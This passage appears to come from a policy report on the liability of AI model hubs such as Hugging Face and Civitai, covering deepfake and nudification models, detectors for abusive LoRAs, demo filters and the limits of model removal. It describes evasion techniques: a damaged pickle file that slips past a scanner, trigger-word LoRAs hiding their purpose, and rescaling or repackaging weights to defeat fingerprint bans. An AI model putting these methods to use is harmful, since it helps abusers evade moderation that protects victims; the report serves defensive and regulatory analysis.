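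Such a law is easiest to defend for the demo, because the hub could have refused to run an anonymous stranger's image editor. For the download, the hub would have to pay for pictures it could not prevent once someone had the file. A sensible hub would then refuse image LoRAs from anyone it could not identify and insure against. That might have prevented the harm, but it would also shut out thousands of hobbyists who make watercolour styles.

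In Case B, the man can probably claim compensation from the firm that made the app. Suppose it launched the app after the directive took effect. The firm is the manufacturer, so he doesn't have to prove that it was careless. It is liable for defects in the model even if it got the model for free. A court can order the firm to disclose its evidence and will presume a defect if the firm refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect was likely. These rules partly make up for the developer's missing safety tests.

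The firm's one serious defence is that the app's bad advice was information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The man's lawyer would answer that the app is software which produces its advice by running, and that the preamble recognises that software can cause damage that way. It would be surprising if courts treated a medical app like a newspaper column, but no court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

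The app store only has to name the firm to escape liability. If the firm goes bankrupt, the man might turn to the companies that supplied the model. The developer is abroad and has no representative. The aggregator would name the hosting company as its supplier, but the hosting company took the weights from a free hub and may have nobody in the EU to name. On a generous reading, the hosting company would then have to pay. But it would reply that the one-month rule never applies, because the man already knows of a liable manufacturer in the EU, the bankrupt firm. The wording seems to support that argument, which would leave him with whatever compensation scheme his country has set up, if any.

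Supporters of this view would close that gap by making the aggregator answer when neither the developer nor the integrator can pay. An aggregator that handles a billion requests a year would need to add only a tenth of a cent to the price of each request to cover €1 million of claims. It could also require customers who build health apps to carry insurance, and charge more for models whose developers have no representative. A free hub that offered the same weights could do neither, and it would be hard to justify making it pay for a medical app it had never heard of.

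## Whether a hub can tell which models are harmful

Platform liability and screening duties only reduce harm if a hub can recognise a harmful model. That is fairly easy when a file contains hidden malicious code or the model's page advertises abuse. It is much harder when an uploader conceals what a fine-tune is for. General models raise a different problem, because a hub can easily tell that people could misuse one, but most people who use it do nothing wrong.

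### Malicious code in model files

A model file should contain only numbers, but one common format, Python's "pickle", can also hold instructions that run as soon as someone loads the file. An attacker can use them to steal passwords or take over the computer. Hugging Face therefore scans uploads with antivirus software and shows which functions a pickle file would call.

Scanners can miss harmful models. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not marked as unsafe. The attacker had deliberately damaged the files at a point after the harmful instructions, so those instructions ran before loading failed. The scanner stopped at the damage and did not flag the files.

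The safetensors format removes most of this danger because its files hold only weights and a short description, with no instructions to run. It is already common among image add-ons. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, examined 63,288 LoRAs from a large hub and could read the structure of 91.5% of them from safetensors files. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) A hub could refuse pickle files, though this would inconvenience people who rely on old models.

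Malware is a good target for a scanner because a program that steals passwords is harmful whoever runs it. But a file without malware can still contain a harmful model, such as the undressing LoRA in Case A, which would pass all of these checks.

### Models labelled for abuse

People who make abusive models usually want others to find the models, so many describe them openly. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched the names, descriptions and tags of image models on Hugging Face and Civitai. They found almost 35,000 models that imitated identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. According to a summary of the study by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, 96% of these models targeted women.

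The total is a poor estimate of how many abusive models exist, because it includes some models that people use for fan art or satire and leaves out any abusive model with an innocent description. Still, three academics using public information found tens of thousands of files that a moderator ought to look at.

Journalists have found such models just as easily. In July 2025 the news site Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and the company removed some but not all (Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). A year later Hugging Face still hosted many others, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Bouchaud and Semenzin also found posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and how well they preserved the victim's face.

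Hugging Face could have found all of this with its own search box, so its failure to remove it had more to do with staffing or priorities than with technology. The company would still need people to check the results, because a filter that deleted everything with "nude" in its name would also delete NudeNet, a nudity detector that moderators need.

Labels also become vaguer once uploaders expect someone to read them. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, a research group, told WIRED that the sample pictures for models of named celebrities were now suggestive instead of explicit. He thought the uploaders had probably realised what would attract moderators' attention.

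Even honest uploaders may be unable to describe their models' risks. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 Americans who make image models as individuals. They mostly supported rules against explicit harms, but said they had no clear way to verify that a model was safe. They had built on models that other people trained, and were unsure how much responsibility they had. They relied more on their own judgement, user comments and the norms of their online communities than on the hubs' policies.

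Of the 19 participants, 12 shared models in private groups on the chat service Discord, and six of those shared them nowhere else. The sample is small and the researchers recruited partly through Discord, so these proportions may not be typical, but a hub cannot screen a model that is never uploaded to it.

### Fine-tunes that conceal their purpose

An uploader who wants to hide a LoRA's purpose can give it an innocent name and description. The file may contain a record of the training, but the uploader can edit it, and many records contain little detail. Africa and colleagues found that 21% of the LoRAs in their survey came from a training program that records details such as the image data and how often each caption appeared. Another 45% came from a program that records little more than the base model, the training length and one trigger word, which users type to activate what the LoRA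 has learned.

A trigger word can hide a LoRA's purpose from anyone who tests it without knowing the word. The uploader can also train the LoRA on ordinary pictures, so that it behaves normally without the word. Only 22 of the 13,224 LoRAs with detailed records showed this combination. This is weak evidence that the trick is rare, because an uploader trying to deceive moderators would probably delete the record.

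Moderators cannot run a suspect LoRA to check whether it produces child abuse material, because generating a test image may itself be a crime. Two research teams have therefore tried to recognise such LoRAs without generating any images.

Africa and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, look only at the weights. In the simplest case, the grid BA that a LoRA adds to the base model has the form

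BA = γ w aᵀ

where a is a cue, such as the trace that a trigger word leaves inside the model, w is the direction in which the LoRA pushes the model's output, and γ is the strength of the push. When a signal x passes through, the LoRA contributes γ(aᵀx)w. The term aᵀx measures how much of the cue is in the signal, and w determines what the LoRA adds to the output in response. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, recovers the direction of w from the file. An uploader who picks another trigger word changes a, and one who rescales the weights changes γ, but neither change affects w.

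The team could not lawfully train abusive LoRAs, so it trained 957 harmless ones on subjects such as birds, textures and faces, and used the apparent age of the faces as a stand-in. Its detector scored 0.993 at telling LoRAs of children, youths and adults apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers hid the age behind a trigger word, the score fell to 0.83, though it was still 0.96 for children. Random noise as large as the weights barely affected the result.

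Detecting apparent age is not the same as detecting abuse, so a filter based only on age might flag a harmless LoRA, such as one an illustrator trains on her own drawings of children for a picture book. The team also found two moderately effective ways to evade the detector, and withheld the details to avoid helping offenders. It did not test LoRAs that alter only the part of the model that processes the prompt.

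*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting abusive LoRAs without generating images. It feeds random noise into a model with the LoRA attached and records the activity in the model's inner layers. The researchers, from MIT, Boston University and the child-protection charity Thorn, tested it on real abusive LoRAs, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. The method caught every abusive LoRA in samples of 18, 34 and 74, one sample for each of three base models. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary LoRAs on two of the models and 4.2% on the third, FLUX.

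These samples are too small to show that the method rarely misses an abusive LoRA. A method that missed 15% of them would have about a 5% chance of catching all 18 in the smallest sample, and one that missed 4% would have about the same chance of catching every one in the sample of 74. The researchers do not claim near-perfect detection in real use. But the results are a big advance on relying on descriptions, and they make it hard to argue that nobody can screen for abusive LoRAs.

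### How many flags would be wrong

Abusive models are a small share of the models on a hub, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag models that aren't abusive. Suppose a detector catches 95% of abusive models and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and Hugging Face runs it on all 2.9 million models it hosted in July 2026. Nobody knows what share of them is abusive, but 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* gives a rough idea of the scale, since 5,000 models would be about 0.17% of that total. At that share, the detector would correctly flag about 4,750 models and wrongly flag about 29,000.

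| Assumed share that is abusive | Abusive models | Caught | Innocent models flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 290 | 276 | 28,997 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,900 | 2,755 | 28,971 | 8.7% |
| 1% | 29,000 | 27,550 | 28,710 | 49% |

If 0.1% of the models are abusive, more than 90% of the detector's flags are wrong. A hub that deleted every flagged model would remove nearly 29,000 non-abusive models and fewer than 2,800 abusive ones. A flag would also be weak evidence that the hub knew a particular model was illegal.

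False alarms are much less of a problem if people check the flags. At 15 minutes each, five people could check the 31,726 flags in the middle row in about a year. After that, the hub would only need to check new uploads. The detector would flag about 26 of the roughly 2,400 models uploaded each day, which is enough work for one or two reviewers, while checking every upload would take about a hundred. The cost of reviewing false alarms is therefore a weak excuse for a company the size of Hugging Face.

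A hub that ran ten such detectors, one for each kind of harm, could flag nearly 10% of uploads and would need about a dozen reviewers. More than two-thirds of the LoRAs in Africa and colleagues' survey were built on FLUX, the model with the 4.2% error rate. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,800 of them. Each detector also works only for the base model it was built for, so the hub would need a new one whenever a new base model became popular.

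Reviewers also need a way to tell correct flags from wrong ones. They can try a suspected undressing tool on a picture of an AI-generated adult. They cannot test a model suspected of producing child abuse material, so they would have to rely on its description, its trigger word and the account's other uploads, or pass the file to an authorised organisation. Running both detection methods would help a little. When Africa and colleagues combined their method with the noise method on harmless LoRAs, the score rose from about 0.98 to at least 0.993.

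### General image models that undress people

WIRED reported that the tools AI Forensics tested were largely presented as general image editors. The July 2026 audit by Bouchaud and Semenzin consisted of three studies, each with different weaknesses.

The researchers first looked for safeguards in the code of hosted demos. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. None checked the visitor's photograph or request, and only 3% checked the finished pictures, mostly with a filter that comes with the image model Stable Diffusion and blocks explicit pictures.

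This method would miss filters outside the demo's code and any refusals the developer had trained into the model. The researchers also did not publish an error rate for the language model's reading of the demos. But a few misread demos would not change the main finding that the people who write popular demos hardly ever add safeguards.

The test described earlier, in which seven of nine leading image-editing models undressed a person on request, is good evidence that people can misuse popular editors without any tricks. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether the same is true of the thousands of less popular demos.

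Of the 1,081 requests to the researchers' decoy demos, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of those, or about 50, involved a minor. Women made up 95% of the people visitors wanted to undress or sexualise. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests, so filters that block celebrities' names would have protected very few of the people in the pictures.

It is doubtful that 73% is a lower bound, although the researchers call it one because they had not advertised the demos for sexual use. To protect visitors' privacy, they recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they cannot tell whether a thousand people or fifty made the requests. Every visitor got an error message, and someone who reworded a failed request five times would have added five distinct requests to the total. People with ordinary requests also have less reason to try an unknown demo, since ChatGPT and Gemini will remove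 a background but refuse to remove clothes.

The audit is strong evidence that people use such demos for abuse, but only weak evidence of how common that abuse is across Hugging Face. Even if the true share of sexual requests were a tenth of the measured share, it would be far too high for a service that edits photographs of strangers.

### Whether Hugging Face could filter its demos

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue on 30 July 2026, two days after the audit came out. Her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) cites WIRED's reports that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. According to those reports, the company had also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was not technically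 possible.

Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried either measure, and which technical limits had stopped it. She also asked how it reviewed demos before they went public, how many it had found that could make NCII, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report one. She asked for answers by 20 August, but a company does not have to reply to a letter from a single senator.

Hugging Face's claim is plausible if it means one filter for the whole site. Uploaders write the code for their demos, so they choose the form in which a photograph reaches the model, and a demo may edit pictures, translate speech or play chess. A central filter would have to work out what each demo was doing. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* (2026) sets out the broader defence that a repository is not a nudification service, and that holding it responsible for what its users do would make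 GitHub and every cloud provider responsible for their users too.

AI Forensics answered the technical part of this defence in August with a prototype that tests each demo from outside. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes two programs that check the image a demo returns. One compares its face with the face in the original photograph, and the other looks for sexual content. If the face matches and the image has become sexual, the demo can undress a real person. A check for nudity alone would also flag demos that draw imaginary people.

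The prototype needs a standard way to send pictures to a demo. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% use Gradio, a free toolkit for building demos that other programs can query automatically. The prototype found multiple demos on Hugging Face that could undress people in pictures.

Bouchaud and Faddoul do not say how many demos the prototype found, how many it missed or how often it was wrong. They admit that the threshold for "the same face" is arbitrary, and that the prototype misses sexual pictures in which the person stays dressed. It also misses demos that make fakes of celebrities without a photograph. An uploader could probably defeat it by programming the demo to refuse the test pictures or changing the model after the test.

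Hugging Face and AI Forensics could both be right. Hugging Face says it cannot check every request on the site, while AI Forensics' prototype checks what a demo is able to do. A hub could protect people in photographs without filtering unrelated programs, such as chess demos. It could test the image-editing demos, repeat the test whenever their code changes, and lend its GPUs only to editors that include a standard filter. Because this would be a condition of using the hub's hardware, the hub could enforce it even if the uploader could not be reached.

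### Demos and downloads

A filter on a demo judges each request, and abusive requests seem to make up a far larger share of requests than abusive models do of files. Suppose the filter is as accurate as the detector in the earlier example and the decoy demos are typical. Of every 1,000 requests, about 606 would ask to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. The filter would block 576 of those and wrongly block 4 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocks would be mistakes. If only 50 of the 1,000 requests were abusive, about 1 in 6 blocks would be mistakes.

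Wrongly blocking a request also does less damage than wrongly deleting a model. The visitor loses one picture and can try again, while the demo stays up for everyone else. The main difficulty is consent, because no filter can detect whether the woman in a photograph agreed to the edit or uploaded it herself. A hub that blocked all nude edits would stop some lawful ones, but people can still edit their own nude pictures on their own computers.

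The claim that a hub cannot recognise abuse is therefore weak for demos, because a simple filter would prevent many of the pictures. In Case A, it would probably have stopped the woman's classmates if they had used the demo. Under both the EU's nudification ban and the Australian duties, it matters whether a company's precautions were reasonable or appropriate, and that depends on what was possible.

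A hub has to decide whether to offer a model for download before it knows who will use it or how. It cannot attach a working filter, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove it. A hub can reasonably check files for malware, search their descriptions for advertised abuse and use the new detectors to choose which LoRAs a person should review. If the uploader in Case A gave the LoRA a harmless name, the hub might still catch it, but the detectors would need training on undressing tools, and nobody has published results for detecting those.

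Screening is of little use for general models. A rule against every downloadable model that can undress someone would have removed seven of the nine that AI Forensics tested, which are also used to restore old photographs and edit adverts. The hub could ask developers to train their models to refuse such requests, but users could train the refusals out again.

In Case B, a hub would not know what to look for. The language model in the health app has no hidden purpose, and its wrong answer about a medicine might appear in one reply out of thousands. A detector for traces of abusive training pictures would find nothing. To catch the error, someone who knows the right answer would have to ask the model about that medicine. The app's maker could have arranged this test before selling the app to patients.

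## Whether removing a model limits access to it

A hub can delete a harmful model it recognises, but people disagree about how much this limits access. Critics say that nobody can recall published weights, because anyone who has the file can upload it somewhere else, so deletion mainly inconveniences honest users. Supporters answer that most people use whatever is easiest to find. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) holds distribution platforms principally responsible for how accessible harmful models are, even though developers make them.

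Both claims can be true, because they concern different people. A hobbyist who has a good graphics card and has already saved a model loses little when a hub deletes it. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may give up after two dead links. The value of removal depends on how many users are like the teenager, and on how quickly someone builds another easy route for them. The largest test so far was at Civitai in 2025.

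### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Until May 2025, Civitai banned non-consensual nudity but allowed models that reproduced real people and models of explicit sex acts. Users could download one of each, combine them on their own computers and post the results elsewhere (Maiberg, 2025, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and flagged 33,804 (15%) as add-ons that imitate a real person.

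Civitai tightened its rules in early May under pressure from its card payment processor, but the processor cut it off anyway. From 23 May users could no longer buy the site's currency or start memberships by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That day Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people because the payment firms it hoped to sign up with required it. It also cited the Take It Down Act and the EU's AI Act, although neither law required a hub to delete such models at the time.

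Some users had foreseen this and had begun saving models through a Discord group, which had over a hundred members by the end of May. Civitai had said that uploaders could still access their models for a short time, but many models disappeared sooner than the group expected. One member told the others that many thousands could no longer be backed up. On Telegram, a prolific maker of non-consensual images complained of being badly affected.

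In July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Members of the group had shared a program that uploaded them in batches. The new pages had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity. Instead, people used a separate website that the group had built. When a visitor entered a model's old name, its old Civitai address or its fingerprint, the site showed sample pictures and links to the copies.

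404 Media located the copies with a list from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, who had recorded the name, address and fingerprint of each deleted model. According to their data, Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, so the copies found on Hugging Face amounted to roughly a tenth. That is a better result for removal than the headlines suggested, but the group that saved the copies may well have started with the most popular models, in which case that tenth could account for most of the use. There may also be copies on people's own computers or on sites that 404 Media didn't search.

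Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still up more than a week later. Transformer then traced much of the collection to a few accounts, one of which mentioned the archiving project in its profile. Hugging Face removed some of the models Transformer reported but left the accounts open, and a spokeswoman invited people to report anything else they found. When Transformer looked again in 2026, most of those accounts still existed, though some or all of their content was gone. Another account offered more than a dozen tools for making nude fakes of political figures. Nobody has published how many of the 5,000 models remain.

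Hugging Face therefore never really tested the critics' claim. Its staff could have used the group's own website to find the copies, closed the handful of accounts behind them and watched for new ones. The company's one fair reason for caution was that its rules did not forbid every model of a real person. Two of the re-uploaded models imitated Vladimir Putin, and someone might want those for satire.

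### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its publisher withdrew it

Runway, the publisher of Stable Diffusion 1.5, withdrew the model from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, but the hub left other people's copies up. The model was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face that month, with over 6 million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Before the withdrawal, Hugging Face and Civitai had been getting questions for the article about why they offered a model whose training data included images of child abuse.

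The writers thought their questions had prompted the removal. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Runway called it a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was maintaining. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down. Civitai kept offering the model, along with hundreds of derivatives, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

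After Runway took down its Stable Diffusion v1.5 page, replacements were easy to find. When aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum why the download no longer worked (*runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*), another member pointed to a page with the same content. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes itself as a mirror of the deprecated original, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes itself as an archival re-upload. Companies that sell access to the model, such as DeepInfra (*Stable-Diffusion-v1-5*), run their own copies and do not need Runway's.

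The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 mattered little, according to the download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Among models posted between August 2024 and August 2025, one copy of it received 2.4% of downloads and another 1.1%, together more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded single model. The study counts only downloads in a model's first year on the hub, in an attempt to exclude old models that software keeps fetching automatically. But a re-upload of a 2022 model counts as new, so automatic downloads probably inflate these figures.

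The episode is weak evidence of how well a hub could limit access to a model if it tried. Hugging Face had no order to remove the model and did not want to, and most people used it for harmless pictures. If the company had wanted to remove the copies, it could have found many of them by searching its own site for the model's name.

### Matching copies and near-copies

Renamed copies are harder to find, and a deletion order that names only one web address doesn't cover the next upload. The order needs to identify the model itself, most simply by the file's fingerprint, which the Civitai archivists also used and which stays the same when someone renames the file. A hub can calculate the fingerprint once for each upload and compare it with a list of banned files in a fraction of a second, with almost no risk of flagging the wrong model.

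Any change to a model file changes its fingerprint, and people often alter files for ordinary reasons. One backup of Runway's model, Hugging Face's *sd1.5backup*, packs the files into a single 15.2 GB compressed archive, and its fingerprint matches none of the files inside. Repackagers' lower-precision versions do not match either. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 language models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, and 8,164 compressed repackagings of such models, about 2.4 for each original. A ban on an original's fingerprint would miss the repackaged versions.

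A LoRA can be changed to have a different fingerprint and still make exactly the same pictures. The software uses only the product of the LoRA's two grids of numbers, B and A. If someone doubles every number in B and halves every number in A, the product stays the same, but nearly every number in the file changes, and so does the fingerprint.

| What someone does | Does the exact fingerprint match? | What would find the copy |
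|---|---|---|
| Uploads the file under another name | Yes | The fingerprint |
| Packs it into a compressed archive | No | Unpacking the archive, then the fingerprint |
| Stores the weights at lower precision | No | Comparing the weights |
| Rescales a LoRA's two grids | No | Comparing the product BA |
| Trains the model a little further | No | Comparing the weights, if the threshold allows for it |
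| Trains a new LoRA on the same pictures | No | Checks for harmful content, not for copies |

To compare weights, a hub can list the numbers of both models in the same order, as w and v, and calculate their similarity:

s = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

A hub can check whether an uploaded model is a copy of one it removed by computing the cosine similarity, s, between the uploaded model's weights, v, and the removed model's weights, w. The similarity is 1 if the weights are identical and close to 0 if the models are unrelated. If v is a copy of w plus random errors whose overall size is a fraction r of w, then s is about 1/√(1 + r²). Rounding errors of 5% give a similarity of about 0.999, and further training that shifts the weights by 10% gives about 0.995. The hub can compare just a sample of the weights, because two unrelated models would typically score within about 0.03 of zero on a sample of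 1,000.

Comparing weights makes it easy to tell that two models belong to the same family. Telling a repackaged copy from a lawful fine-tune is much harder, because scores of 0.999 and 0.995 are so close and some fine-tunes change the weights less than rounding does. In its 2025 letter to GitHub, eSafety asked about "the same or substantially the same model" as Stable Diffusion 1.5. A person would have to decide what "substantially" covers. A threshold loose enough to catch every altered copy would also catch lawful fine-tunes, such as models that hobbyists had trained to paint watercolours.

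Matching also works only against models that somebody has already identified, so detectors and reviewers have to catch new undressing tools. But once a reviewer has rejected a file, matching spares other reviewers from assessing it again. It would have stopped anyone from moving Civitai's unaltered files to Hugging Face in bulk. Uploaders could have altered each file first, but they would then have had to index the new versions for their users.

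### How concentrated downloads are

If most people get their models from a few places, those places have a lot of influence over what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* recorded 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models, counting each user at most once a day for each model. Almost half of those downloads were of 2,875 popular models, which averaged roughly 380,000 downloads each, compared with about 1,300 for the rest.

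Among models posted in the last year of the data, the top ten accounts received 53% of downloads, while the top ten models received 13%. Several of those accounts belong to repackagers, and three repackaging groups together received over 22%. Downloads became less concentrated between 2022 and 2024 and more concentrated again in 2025, mainly because of Chinese developers.

For a general model like the one in Case B, these figures suggest that a hub could easily reach most users by posting a warning on the developer's page and the pages of the main repackagers. Deleting those pages would affect just as many people, most of whom use the model lawfully.

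Most abusive models are not among the most downloaded. The deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted averaged about 430 downloads each, so removing any one of them affects few people. But a few accounts uploaded much of the Civitai collection, and 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the repackaged copies in its survey. Closing an account therefore removes more than deleting a file does, until someone else takes over.

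The download records cover only Hugging Face, so they show how use is spread within that hub but not how much people depend on it. They also leave out models that were no longer available when the researchers collected the data, so they can't show what happened to downloads after a removal.

### Services that an operator can switch off

When people reach a model through a website, the operator can cut them off without having to find copies of the model. The British company behind three nudification services blocked Australian users after a warning from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, in 2025. The services had been involved in cases concerning images of pupils at Australian schools, and the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, expected the block to have a "tangible impact" on the number of children harmed.

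She is probably right that some people stopped. The services needed no skill or equipment, and pupils who lost access had no saved copy to keep using. But the 100,000 visits a month may include repeat visits by the same people, and the announcement gives no figures for what the visitors did next. The services remained open to other countries, and users can often get round a national block with software that disguises their location.

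Users can also turn to many other services. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, found 54 commercial nudification apps in posts on six Reddit forums. In one exchange, a user complained that an undressing bot on Telegram had stopped working. Someone replied that another app used to come back after takedowns, and a third person posted a link to an alternative. Users earned free credits for recruiting customers, which gave them a reason to post such links. More than a quarter of those who promoted an app promoted several.

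A change by an operator can still have a visible effect. One app dominated the promotion on these forums until October 2025, when its terms gave the company the right to cancel users' credits. Mentions then fell sharply, and most that remained were complaints. The company had only made promotion less rewarding, without closing the app or adding any safeguard, which suggests that at least some of this activity depends on convenience and money.

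### Where people went

Three studies looked for signs that people move elsewhere when a site closes or bans something. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large site for sharing sexual deepfakes. It shut on 5 May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. The researchers followed three other sites for 23 weeks. For each site, they combined other pornographic sections into a benchmark that had moved in step with the deepfake section before the events, then measured how far the two diverged.

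Activity rose on all three sites. The deepfake section of one unnamed site received about 737 more posts a week than its benchmark, and a 4chan board where people mostly request such images received about 3,294 more. On the third site, posts labelled as AI-generated rose by about 103 a week, while those labelled "fakes" or "celebrities" did not change significantly.

This is good evidence that the closure did not end the activity, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase. On the first site, the rise began in March, before both the closure and Civitai's ban. 4chan had been offline for part of April, and the study compared only ten boards, too few for the 4chan result to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Free video generators were also improving, which would increase deepfakes but not other pornography. The closure and Civitai's ban came in the same month, so the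 study cannot separate their effects.

Medeiros and colleagues looked at the trade in tools as well as images. In 282,154 posts from a 4chan thread, mentions of models, LoRAs and similar resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban. Guides posted there linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities through torrents, which let users share files directly between their computers. The researchers suggest that people may have moved there from Civitai, but their data begin on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so they cannot compare activity before and after it.

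The same thread also contains evidence that removal does limit access. One user wrote that people had been making private LoRAs since the ban, and that those for two celebrities could not be found. The researchers could match only 62 of 17,702 requests for someone to make an image with a reply that supplied something, though they may have missed some replies. Many people who wanted such images evidently could not make their own, and removing easy tools is most likely to affect them.

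Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, followed links on 4chan's request board in early 2026. They found 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexually explicit, and 98.7% of the links led to a single archive of models removed from other sites. Nearly all the models on the archive had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. 63% of them had disappeared from their original hub at least once, but people could still download them. The researchers conclude that hubs should do more to stop harmful models before publication.

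The 63% figure does not show that most deletions fail, because the researchers collected only links that still worked, which excluded any model that had vanished altogether. The other 37%, about 530 models, had never left their original hub. If nearly everyone on the board relies on one archive, that archive is an obvious target, and it needs a company to host it, as MrDeepfakes did.

Restrictions at other hubs have made some models harder to share. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment processors. Makers were "running out of easy hosting options", according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment firms have no influence over a site that takes no money for such models, which helps to explain why makers moved them to Hugging Face.

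### What removal can achieve on each route

Deleting a downloadable model stops new people from getting it at that address and makes it harder to find through search. It has no effect on people who already have the file. Removal therefore works best early, before archivists and repackagers have made copies, and it works better when the hub also closes the uploader's account and blocks matching files. In Case A, deleting the LoRA might protect the next victim from someone who had not yet downloaded it. Civitai's ban on models of particular people would have done little for this woman, because her classmates needed only one photograph of her and a general undressing tool. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the fakes on the request board showed people who were not celebrities.

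Switching off a hosted demo limits access more than removing the model does, because most visitors probably have neither the hardware nor the patience to run the model themselves. The uploader can open the same demo on another account, so the hub has to check new demos against the ones it has closed. If it does, anyone who wants to abuse the model has to find one of the other services, of which there were dozens in late 2025.

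If an aggregator drops the model in Case B, the health app loses access immediately, but the app's maker can probably switch to another hosting company by changing a few lines of code. The interruption still forces the maker to find out why the aggregator dropped the model. If the aggregator tells its customers the reason, a maker that keeps using the same weights can no longer claim it didn't know. Removing the app from a store only stops new installations.

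Nobody has measured how many people try to get a removed model and give up. The companies hold much of the data. Civitai has download counts for the models it deleted, Hugging Face has them for the copies, and an operator that blocks a country can count the attempts to connect from there. Researchers would also need figures from before a ban and from the sites where people might go afterwards. A regulator that orders a removal could require the platform to keep these records for a few months before and after it.

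## What identity checks and marketplace liability have done in practice

Regulators have more experience with identity checks and stand-in liability for apps and physical goods than for AI models. Most of the results are counts of listings, removals and unsafe products, and few include a comparison that could show what the rules changed.

### Apple's removal of apps without trader status

Apple removed more than 135,000 apps from its EU stores after the deadline for declaring trader status passed on 17 February 2025, according to an Appfigures count reported in ProPakistani's *Apple Hits EU App Stores With the Biggest Mass Removal of Apps* (2025). That is equivalent to about one in 16 of the 2.17 million apps listed worldwide in Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*.

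Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) lists 48,205 apps removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, mostly because they were outdated. It has no category for missing trader status, so it can't be used to check the count. Apple presumably did not count removals for missing trader status as content moderation.

Developers could get an app back by supplying their details (Jackson, 2025, *EU App Store*). The 135,000 removed apps therefore probably include abandoned apps whose makers no longer read Apple's e-mails, live apps that soon returned, and apps whose makers chose to leave. Business users filed only 48 complaints about restricted apps or closed accounts in the year to July 2025 (Apple, *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*). The number may be low because most of the apps were abandoned, or because supplying the details was easier than complaining.

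The rule was hardest on individuals who earned a little from their apps. Anyone with income from sales or advertising could count as a trader, and a trader without an office had to publish a home address. heise online's *Missing retailer information* reports that some small developers, especially in the United States, said they would rather leave the EU stores, but it does not estimate how many did.

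Ernst & Young audited Apple's checks on traders for the year to May 2025. Apple's *Independent Audit on the App Store* (2025) reports that Apple had collected and verified every required detail for the traders that the auditors sampled. Apple compared companies' details with a commercial business register and asked individuals for documents. But until the February deadline, several self-declared traders had apps on sale without the contact details that buyers should have seen. Apple took those apps down and blocked unverified traders from the EU stores.

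The auditors examined Apple's records and procedures, so they would not have noticed a good forgery that Apple had accepted. The audit also does not show that anyone used the private records. Apple told the auditors that no third party had asked for trader information. EU authorities sent Apple 473 requests for information in the first half of 2025, but that total covers all the store's users, including customers.

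Apple checks developers' identities before they can submit an app, but it still closed 192,702 developer accounts for fraud worldwide in 2025. It is unclear from this figure how many of those accounts had passed the check, or how many more there would have been without it.

### The first months of Android verification

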